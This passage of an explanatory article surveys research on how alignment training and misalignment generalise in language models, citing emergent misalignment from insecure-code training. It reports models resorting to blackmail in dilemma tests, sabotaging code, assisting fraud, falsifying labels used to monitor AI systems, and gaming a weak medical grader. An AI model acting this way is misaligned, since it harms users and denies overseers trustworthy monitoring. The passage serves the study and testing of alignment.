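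Other evidence is less encouraging. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems, and coached whistleblowers.

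OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly.

The two companies' results may not conflict, because differences between their experiments could explain why the lesson lasted in one case and faded in the other. They used different models, documents and tests. Anthropic also followed its documents with training that encouraged the same behaviour, while OpenAI followed its documents with training for reasoning. Testing both models with the same documents and each kind of later training would help to show which difference matters.

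### What decides whether a lesson stays narrow

A learned behaviour is more likely to reappear when the new situation resembles the training examples. When Betley and colleagues asked their eight questions in a code-like format, the models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers. Some models that had seemed aligned on the ordinary questions also gave misaligned answers in this format. When they trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, misalignment was likewise strongest when the question had the same layout as the training data. A test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore underestimate how far a behaviour spreads.

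Variety in training helps a model learn the intended lesson, because it removes accidental features that the model might otherwise learn instead. Randomly placed coins did this in CoinRun. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to training conversations about harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but the model's behaviour in the agent dilemmas improved faster, presumably because it stopped associating good behaviour with plain conversation.

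Changing the instructions around an answer can also change what a model learns from it. When the user explicitly asked for insecure code, writing it was compatible with good character. Kutasov and colleagues did the reverse, training the model on answers in which the assistant behaved well despite an instruction to stop at nothing. This reduced misaligned behaviour more than the same approach without the ruthless instruction, possibly because good behaviour under a neutral instruction may only reflect the instruction, whereas under a ruthless one it has to come from the model.

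The proportion of bad examples also matters. In work that Betley and colleagues cite, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. Brief training on good examples afterwards greatly reduced it, even when those examples came from a different subject. An occasional grading error is therefore less worrying than a consistent one. This is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, because answers that earn undeserved credit become more common as training continues, as happened with the weak medical judge. Nobody has established whether the 75% threshold applies to such errors, which usually involve incomplete answers rather than malicious ones.

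Stopping training early does not reliably teach a model a narrow skill without broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested an open model every ten steps as it learned to write insecure code. After about 40 steps, it began to show more signs of misalignment than a model trained on secure code, while its skill at the coding task was still improving. Stopping before then would have left the model less skilled at the task.

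The remaining option is to test the model outside the task it was trained on. For a medical model, that could mean asking about law or money, giving it tools, changing its name and instructions, and comparing its answers with those of the reference model. Such a test is a useful warning only if the model hasn't been trained on similar questions. When Anthropic trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in its test, the model's score on the test improved but its results on a broader assessment did not, so the test could no longer detect the remaining problem.
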